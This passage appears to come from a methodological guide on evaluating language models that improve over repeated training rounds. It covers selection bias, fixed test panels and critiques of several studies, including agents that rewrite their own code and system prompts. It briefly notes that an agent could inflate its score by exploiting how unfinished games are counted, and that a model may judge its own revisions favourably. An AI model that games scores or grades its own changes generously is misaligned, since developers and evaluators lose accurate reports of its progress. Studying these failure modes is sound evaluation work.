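A frozen control helps if the developers have already selected the problems. They test an untrained copy of the base model on those problems, with the same number of new answers as the trained model, and subtract its score from the trained model's. In the example with evenly spread solve rates, a trained model might solve 18% of the problems that the base model had failed eight times. The untrained copy would solve 10%, so the gain would be 8 points.

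The full test result should appear beside the subset result. The failed problems in this example make up one-ninth of the test, so a gain of 8 points on them adds only 0.9 points overall. If the full score rises by less than that, the model must have got worse on other problems.

Formulas can estimate the bias without new samples, but they are less reliable. Hu and Tang used logs from their loops to shrink each reported gain. In 151 runs with 16 selection problems, this largely removed the bias on average, but it left errors from −8.5 to +5.8 points in individual settings.

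Testing the first and last versions on 64 new problems removed the average bias and reduced the typical error of a reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, using about a tenth of the loop's evaluation budget. That error is still too large for most claims about training, and detecting a gain of a few points would take several hundred new problems.

Developers should also reserve one test and run it only once, after they have fixed the checkpoint, the prompt and the sampling settings. If they change something because the result is disappointing and then rerun the test, it becomes another selection set, and they need new problems to get an unbiased score.

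## Following one model over many rounds

A reserved test gives one trustworthy comparison of a model before and after training. Developers who train for ten or twenty rounds also need to know when the gains stopped and whether the model lost other abilities.

Slow losses are easy to miss if developers compare each version only with the one before it. Suppose a model loses one point per round on some ability, and each test score has a standard error of 2 points. The difference between two successive scores then has a standard error of 2.8 points, so a one-point drop could easily be missed. After ten rounds the model has lost ten points, which a comparison with the original model would show clearly.

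Mistakes can also build up. If a model's own judgments determine which answers it trains on, a mistake it accepts in one round becomes more common in the next.

### Four or five rounds of progress

In *Progress or Regress?*, published in July 2024, Wu and colleagues examined whether models got worse in some ways as their scores rose. They compared three iterative training methods on LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. The first fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers in every round. The second used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the correct one more likely relative to the incorrect one. The third alternated between the two.

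LLaMA-2-7B made the largest gain on grade-school mathematics, rising from 41.6% to 53.9% on GSM8K with repeated fine-tuning. The 41.6% is its score after the first round, which always trained on the dataset's own solutions, so the gain isn't measured from the raw base model. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the best later round beat the first by only 1.8 to 4.6 points, depending on the model. Wu and colleagues picked that round by its score on the same 500 test problems, so part of these gains is probably luck.

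The researchers then took the problems that a later version of Mistral-7B answered correctly and the first-round version missed, and gave the first-round version up to 64 more attempts at each. It solved nearly all of them. The researchers conclude that the later rounds taught the model to pick the right answer more often, not to solve new kinds of problem.

Random guessing could explain the result on the common-sense questions, which have five options each, but it is unlikely to explain the results on word problems and code. The test also covered only problems that the later model solved on its first attempt, so it would have missed any that the model had just begun to solve occasionally.

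The model's answers also became more alike. Wu and colleagues sampled 50 answers per problem after each round and measured how much the wording, meaning and equations varied. All three measures fell for both correct and incorrect answers. Less variety can mean that the model has settled on one good method, but it also leaves the model less to learn from in the next round.

For their last test, they trained on GSM8K and tested on algebra problems from the harder MATH collection, which come in five levels of difficulty. Two of the methods made the model worse at these unfamiliar problems. Repeated DPO made it better overall, but widened the gap between the easiest and hardest levels, which Wu and colleagues calculate as

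gap = (score on level 1 − score on level 5) / score on level 1

They interpret the wider gap as progress on simple problems at the expense of complex ones, but by this formula the gap can widen even when the model improves on both. If the level 1 score rises from 40% to 60% and the level 5 score from 5% to 6%, the gap widens from 0.875 to 0.90. Only a fall in the level 5 score would show that the model had lost ability on hard problems.

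### Different benchmarks, different histories

After the same round of training, a model can look better on one benchmark and worse on another. *UCoder* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Coder models for six rounds without any outside problems or solutions. Each model invented programming problems, wrote about 100 tests for each problem and sampled many solutions. The researchers grouped together solutions that passed and failed the same tests, then trained the model on one solution from the largest group. Like majority voting, this fails when most of the solutions share a mistake.

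The table shows scores for the 32-billion-parameter model. Round 0 is the model after a first fine-tuning on seed data.

| Round | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench, hard part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.0 | 86.2 | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| 1 | 87.8 | 89.9 | 17.6 | 23.6 |
| 2 | 86.6 | 88.4 | 16.0 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 87.8 | 88.9 | 19.8 | 22.3 |
| 4 | 89.0 | 89.7 | 21.4 | 27.7 |
| 5 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 22.9 | 24.3 |
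| 6 | 88.4 | 89.2 | 22.9 | 23.6 |

Most of the gain on MBPP came in the first round. On LiveCodeBench, a developer would have reported a loss of 6 points by stopping after round 2, but a gain of 0.8 points by stopping after round 6. The percentages fit a set of 131 problems, so the whole swing is nine problems, from 21 solved to 30.

On the hard part of BigCodeBench, which tests code that calls many software libraries, all six later scores are below the first. This is weaker evidence of a lost ability than it looks, because all six comparisons use the same starting score. If the round 0 model was lucky on that test, every later round would seem worse. Testing the round 0 model again would be the easiest way to check.

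The headline results come from round 6 for the 7-billion-parameter model, round 5 for the 14-billion one and round 4 for the 32-billion one. The developers chose these rounds using the same benchmarks they report, so the headline scores are probably slightly too high.

### A collapse that may be partly an illusion

*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) reports a much larger decline. Lin trained Qwen2.5 models on competitive programming with REINFORCE, a simple form of reinforcement learning, and rewarded only programs that the grader accepted. In one run of the 7-billion-parameter model, the success rate rose from 25% to 81% within 50 training steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200.

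Lin then split the training into "campaigns", each continuing from the one before. The table shows the success rates at the start and end of three 50-step campaigns. Two versions included a penalty for drifting from a reference model, which was meant to prevent a collapse.

| Version | Campaign 1 | Campaign 2 | Campaign 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 25% → 6% | 63% → 75% | 69% → 22% |
| Fixed penalty | 25% → 7% | 56% → 10% | 75% → 8% |
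| Rising penalty | 31% → 0% | 63% → 6% | 63% → 0% |

Lin concludes that every version collapses and that the penalties make recovery harder. But the version with the rising penalty scored 0% at the end of campaign 1 and 63% at the start of campaign 2. If the second campaign began from the final model of the first, the model was not trained between those two scores, so the difference must come mostly from which problems it attempted. The model gave 16 answers per problem, and all nine starting scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, to the nearest percent, so some of them may be based on a single problem.

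In the main experiment, Lin chained ten campaigns of 20 steps each. On average, a campaign's highest score was 17.6 points above its final score, which Lin treats as a smaller version of the same collapse. Chance alone could produce this gap, because the highest of 20 scores is usually partly luck. A model whose ability never changed would show the same gap if its scores varied independently with a standard deviation of about 9 points. Lin also found that a single step accounted for 78% of the typical drop and calls this a cliff, but random noise could also make scores drop sharply in a single step.

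The held-out tests give conflicting evidence about whether the model got worse. After five campaigns of plain training, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 12.3% on one set of Python problems and 41.5% on another. An untrained 32-billion-parameter model scored 37.7% and 34.2% on the same sets, so they seem about equally hard. The smaller model's first result is about half its original score of 25.0%, but its second is higher than the larger model's score on the same problems.

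The comparisons between methods are somewhat better evidence, because the same measurement problems affected every method. After ten campaigns, plain REINFORCE averaged 11.8% over five runs, and GRPO, the group-based algorithm used in much of RLVR, ended at 20.7%. Stopping each campaign soon after its expected peak and continuing from the best checkpoint gave 22.2% over three runs. One run that combined GRPO with early stopping scored 33–34% in its eighth and ninth campaigns and 0% at the end of its tenth.

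Models sometimes break down completely, as Xu and colleagues' models did when they began repeating themselves endlessly. But a score of zero at the end of a training run isn't enough to show that this has happened. Developers should retest the final version on a fixed set of problems and read some of its answers.

### Puzzles larger than the training puzzles

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of these problems by using logic puzzles of controlled difficulty. In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which from what they say. Each puzzle has one correct solution, and adding people makes the puzzle harder.

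The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on puzzles with two or three people and tested it on puzzles with up to eight. The model judged each of its own answers several times, and the researchers kept only answers on which a large enough share of the verdicts agreed. They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. The last row of the table shows the result of one round that used correct verdicts instead of the model's own.

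| | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| After 1 round | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
| After 2 rounds | 74.2% | 46.9% | 20.3% | 43.3% |
| After 3 rounds | 75.2% | 49.6% | 19.7% | 44.1% |
| 1 round, correct verdicts | 78.4% | 52.6% | 21.4% | 46.6% |

The gains flatten even sooner than the table suggests. Qi and colleagues tried four agreement thresholds in each round, and the table shows only the best one. Averaged over all four, the scores after the three rounds are 39.6%, 42.2% and 42.4%, so the third round added just 0.2 points.

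The model improved on puzzles larger than any it had trained on. Over three rounds, the log-odds of success rose by 0.6 on the smallest puzzles and by 0.8 on each of the two larger groups. The gap between the easiest and hardest groups, calculated with the formula from *Progress or Regress?*, narrowed from 0.83 to 0.74. Repeated training on a model's own answers therefore doesn't always favour easy problems.

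The share of puzzles solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only slightly, from 78.0% to 78.8%. Qi and colleagues conclude that the training mainly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. That is the most natural reading, although the total would also barely change if the model began solving some puzzles and stopped solving about as many others.

The plateau came from the model's verdicts, not from a limit on what it could learn from small puzzles. When the researchers used correct verdicts in the third round instead, the score rose from 43.3% to 52.6%. Using them after only one round of self-training gave 53.2%, so the second round had not helped the model benefit from correct verdicts.

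The verdicts were poor at first but improved with training. In a check on 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the untrained model accepted 26 of the correct ones and 21 of the incorrect ones. After one round, it accepted 31 correct answers and 9 incorrect ones. The share of accepted answers that were correct rose from 55% to 78%, so mistakes don't always build up from round to round. A model with 1 billion parameters had less success, as its score fell at three of the four thresholds and rose only from 7.8% to 8.4% at the fourth.

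Larger models may need less outside help. When a 12-billion-parameter Gemma could revise its answers in response to its own criticism, one round of training raised its score from 47.5% to 52.8%, close to the 53.6% it reached with correct verdicts.

### Agents that learn without training

An agent, a model that acts through tools over many steps, can also improve while its parameters stay the same. *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) let an agent save programs, strategies and notes in files between games. After each batch of training games, the agent reviewed its moves and revised these files. Every new game started with a blank conversation, so the agent could carry over only what the files contained.

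In the harder of two chess settings, each version played 24 held-out games against the chess program Stockfish, 12 at the strengths used in training and 12 at a higher strength. A win counted as one point and a draw as half. Claude Fable 5's score rose from 37.5% before any revisions to an average of 73.3% after rounds 16 to 20. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 25.0% to 66.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from nearly zero to 36.9%. Several other models hardly improved or got worse.

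The starting scores are uncertain because each comes from only 12 games. For Claude Fable 5, the standard error is up to about 14 points at the start and 6 points for the later average, so the gain of 36 points is probably real but could easily be 15 points smaller or larger. Replaying the first version a few more times would have narrowed this range with little extra effort.

Gains against the stronger chess opponent were generally smaller or less consistent. Results in other games were mixed. In Go on a small board, Claude Fable 5 rose from 20% to 80% against familiar opponents and from 0% to 50% against a stronger one. In Hex, where players try to connect two sides of a board, GPT-5.6 Sol gained more against the stronger opponent (from 28.1% to 78.1%) than against the familiar ones (from 40% to 77.5%).

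These gains belong to the whole agent, including the files it saved. Claude Fable 5 wrote its own chess program and kept improving it after defeats, which is a useful ability but doesn't mean the model itself understands chess positions better. Singh and colleagues also counted unfinished games as losses, so an agent could raise its score by learning to move before it reached its time or output limit. The agents also spent extra computation reviewing their games. A control agent that did the same amount of reviewing without seeing any results would show how much the experience itself contributed.

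An agent can lose an ability even when its saved files don't change. In versions two to eight of its chess agent, GPT-5.5 used its saved tools for nearly every relevant move. From version nine on, it used the same tools for only a third to a half of relevant moves. Claude Opus 5 improved substantially at Go until its last revision, when a mistake in building a tool made its score drop sharply. A report of only its first and last scores would have missed most of this.

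Agents can also need very different amounts of computation for the same number of rounds. Singh and colleagues fitted a curve to each agent's scores in chess, Go and Hex, and divided the gain by the cost of reaching 90% of the full rise. By this measure, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 298 points per $1,000 and Claude Fable 5 gained 57, although Claude Fable 5 reached the highest level. These figures depend on the companies' prices as well as how well the agents learn.

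### Agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent consists of a language model and its scaffolding, the program that gives the model tools and organises its work. Since the scaffolding is code, the agent can edit it. In the 2000s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine" that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that a change was an improvement. Current systems judge changes by test results instead of proofs.

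The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) keeps an archive of agent versions. It picks one, has it edit its own code after a failed task, tests the result and adds it to the archive. Weaker versions stay available because later edits to them may lead to a better agent.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave the agent more evidence for each edit. Besides looking at a single failure, the agent could compare its attempts at two different tasks, or compare its attempt with one by an agent from another branch of the archive. The system chose which agents to edit by how often they and their descendants had solved tasks. The model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, stayed the same throughout.

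After 24 edits and 200 test attempts, the agent's score on a 60-task sample of Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, had risen from 50.8% to 93.2%. On a sample of SWE-bench Verified, it rose from 68.3% to 78.3% (41 to 47 of 60 tasks). The system had selected agents by their results on these same tasks, so either gain could have been partly specific to them. The Polyglot gain doesn't seem to have been, because the final agent scored 93.3% on all 225 tasks and so did about as well on the 165 outside the sample.

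Liu and colleagues also tested the Polyglot agent on other benchmarks and ran the SWE-bench agent's scaffolding with other models, in both cases without further edits to the evolved code.

| What changed | Original scaffolding | Evolved scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| New benchmark: SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| New benchmark: SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 55.0% |
| New model: DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 66.7% |
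| New model: DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 75.0% |

The benchmark gains are encouraging but small. The percentages are consistent with samples of 60 tasks, which would make the gains 6 and 8 tasks. If the scores are treated as independent, neither gain is clearly above zero by itself, and their average is about two standard errors above zero.

The gains with new models are larger, but these models attempted the same 60 tasks that had guided the edits, so the results show that the new code works with other models but not that it works on new problems. The original scaffolding also seems to have suited the DeepSeek models badly, since both scored well below the smaller Qwen model with it. Part of their gain may therefore come from fixing problems that a better starting scaffold wouldn't have had.

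Each result also comes from very few runs of the evolutionary process. In a single comparison, an earlier system that learns from one failure at a time reached 77.9% on the Polyglot sample. Repeating both processes several times would show how much of the difference between that score and 93.2% comes from the method.

### Judging self-made changes again

An agent that keeps accepting its own changes isn't necessarily improving. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. The models tested their drafts and decided when to stop. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped on their own in every run, but GPT-4o did so in only 11% of its runs. Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 revisions.

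Stroganov designed a blind audit to check whether accepted revisions were improvements. The audit took a question the model had used to test a revision and generated two new answers, one with the old instructions and one with the new. A judge compared the answers without knowing which was which, then compared them again in the opposite order. The result counted only if the judge preferred the same answer both times.

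Generating new answers is the most valuable part of this design, because the model may have accepted a revision after one lucky test conversation. Asking new questions would be even safer, because the model may have tailored the revision to the old question.

Checking both orders removes judgments that depend only on which answer comes first. Some chance judgments remain, because a judge that picked at random would still choose the same answer in both orders half the time. The same model also made the revisions and judged them, so its judgments may be biased toward its own changes. A preference for the new answers would show that the model rates its changes as improvements, but not that they make its answers more accurate or useful.

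The audit covered 76 comparisons over five models, or about 15 per model. If all 15 verdicts were clear, at least 12 would have to favour the same side for the result to be significant at the 5% level. Such a small audit can detect a strong preference but not a modest improvement. For code and mathematics, developers can replace the judge with tests or known answers and compare many more revisions.

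### A routine for successive rounds

Developers can catch most of these problems by planning the measurements before the first round.

1. **Keep a fixed panel of test problems.** Test every version on the same problems, with the same grader, and never train on them. Before training starts, test the original model several times, because every later comparison depends on its score.
2. **Add fresh problems each round.** Give them to the original model as well as the current one, so that a change in difficulty doesn't look like a change in ability.
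3. **List the abilities that must not fall.** Include harder problems, other programming languages and any task that users already rely on. Set each limit relative to the original model.
4. **Use the same sampling budget throughout.** Fix the number of answers, the temperature, the token limit and, for agents, the time and tools allowed.

In this invented example, the developers use the panel to guide their decisions. The fresh problems show whether progress on the panel still reflects wider progress.

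| Round | Panel: original → current | Gain | Fresh problems: original → current | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% → 46% | 6 | 41% → 47% | 6 |
| 5 | 40% → 58% | 18 | 35% → 47% | 12 |
| 10 | 40% → 66% | 26 | 44% → 56% | 12 |

Between rounds 5 and 10, the model gained another 8 points on the panel but made no further gain over the original model on fresh problems, so the later progress was probably specific to the panel. Its raw score on fresh problems rose from 47% to 56% because the round 10 problems were easier. Without the original model's scores, the developers would have mistaken this rise for improvement.

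Developers can average neighbouring rounds to see when gains have flattened. If each score has a standard error of 2 points and the errors are independent, comparing averages of three rounds instead of single rounds lowers the standard error of the difference from 2.8 points to 1.6. Plotting every round also stops anyone from reporting only the best one.

Losses in other abilities must be measured against the original model because small permitted losses add up. A rule that each version may score at most 2 points below its predecessor would allow a loss of 20 points in ten rounds. Developers should also expect false alarms. If they check ten abilities after each of ten rounds, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, they will see about five alarms even if nothing has changed. Before rejecting a version, they should retest it and the original with newly generated answers.

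A larger sampling budget can raise a model's score even if the model has not improved. If a model has a 5% chance of solving each problem per attempt, moving from 8 attempts to 16 raises the share of problems solved at least once by 22 percentage points. When evaluators need a larger budget, for instance because the model has started writing longer answers, they should retest the original model with that budget too.
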